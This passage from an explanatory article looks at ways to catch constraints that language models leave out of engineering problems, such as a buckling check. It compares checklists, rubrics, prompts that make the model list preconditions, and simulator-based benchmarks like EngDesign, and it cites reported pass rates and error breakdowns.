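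On the open-ended problems, human experts averaged 8.58, the best models scored about 7, and small models scored below 4. The models did best at extracting information and worst at applying engineering knowledge and handling uncertainty, the abilities most needed when constraints are unstated.

The human average is a demanding standard, because it came from award-winning competition entries and from top students who answered rewritten versions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

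### Listing the preconditions first

Checklists and rubrics need an expert, but a model can also write its own list. Li and colleagues told three models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. Single-try accuracy rose from 70.3% to 79.3% for Llama 4 Scout and from 81.7% to 88.0% for GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started at 86.0%, didn't improve. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction may have helped just by making the models think for longer.

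A vaguer instruction can also work. When Ma and colleagues added "Please solve these problems with criticism" to their questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed questions rose from 43.6% to 66.9%, and its accuracy on sound ones fell by only 1.4 points. But Madiraju's instruction to check the premises first, described earlier, made a small model much worse at answerable questions. The wording and the model both seem to matter, so anyone who uses such an instruction should also test it on sound problems.

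A list of preconditions also helps people. An engineer who reads a list containing only "the rod must not yield" can quickly see that conditions are missing, which is harder to notice in a page of calculations.

### Running the design in a simulator

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which models produce complete designs, such as controllers, circuits and structures. Specialist software such as MATLAB checks whether the designs work in 34 of the tasks, and scripts written for each task check the other 67. A design passes only if it meets every requirement.

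OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, at 34.4%. The researchers then gave the models their test results on 71 selected tasks and let them revise their designs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks, but the models still failed the analogue circuit tasks.

Guo and colleagues also classified the errors in failed designs. Breaking a stated constraint accounted for 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 36% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, while calculation errors accounted for 6% and 7%. A model can break a constraint without omitting it, by trying to meet a limit and missing. A simulator detects the failure in either case, without anyone reading the reasoning. Both models are well behind today's, so the pass rates are out of date, but the method still works for newer models.

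A simulator can also reveal a failure that the designer never mentioned, if the simulation includes it. An ordinary linear stress simulation of a perfectly straight rod under 10 kN gives a stress of 31.8 MPa and no sideways movement. The engineer has to run a buckling analysis to see the rod buckle.

### Problems that nobody has solved before

Each of these methods depends on somebody having thought of the constraint, as the rod shows.

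| Method | Who supplies the constraints | When it catches the missing buckling check |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Experts, from past work of the same type | The list includes buckling |
| Rubric | Whoever wrote the criteria for this problem | The criteria give credit for a buckling check |
| Listing preconditions | The model that is solving the problem | The model thinks of buckling |
| Simulator | Whoever set up the simulation | The engineer runs a buckling analysis |

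This limitation is modest for familiar problems. Engineers have known about buckling for centuries, so any decent checklist for columns includes it. But a new material, shape or use can fail in a way that no checklist includes yet, and a language model's training data won't describe that failure either.

Using several methods together helps only if the people or models that write them miss different constraints. A model that omits buckling from its solution may also omit it from its list of preconditions, its rubric and its simulation script. An engineer from another field, or a model from another company, is more likely to add a missing constraint, though Li and colleagues found that models from many companies can make the same omission.

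A checker can look for a missing constraint without knowing what it is, by listing the facts in the problem that the solution never used. For the rod, these are its length, its stiffness and its pinned ends, and an engineer who didn't know about buckling could still ask why they didn't affect the answer. Similarly, a solution for the 12 m well might never use the fact that the pump stands at the top. This check also flags irrelevant details, and it misses the constraint if the problem leaves out the crucial fact.

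The other option is to build the design and test it. A real rod buckles at its limit even if nobody expected it to, so a load test can reveal constraints that no list contains. But the test covers only the conditions it was run under. A new rod that carries 3 kN for an hour in a laboratory could still fail outdoors after ten years of rust.
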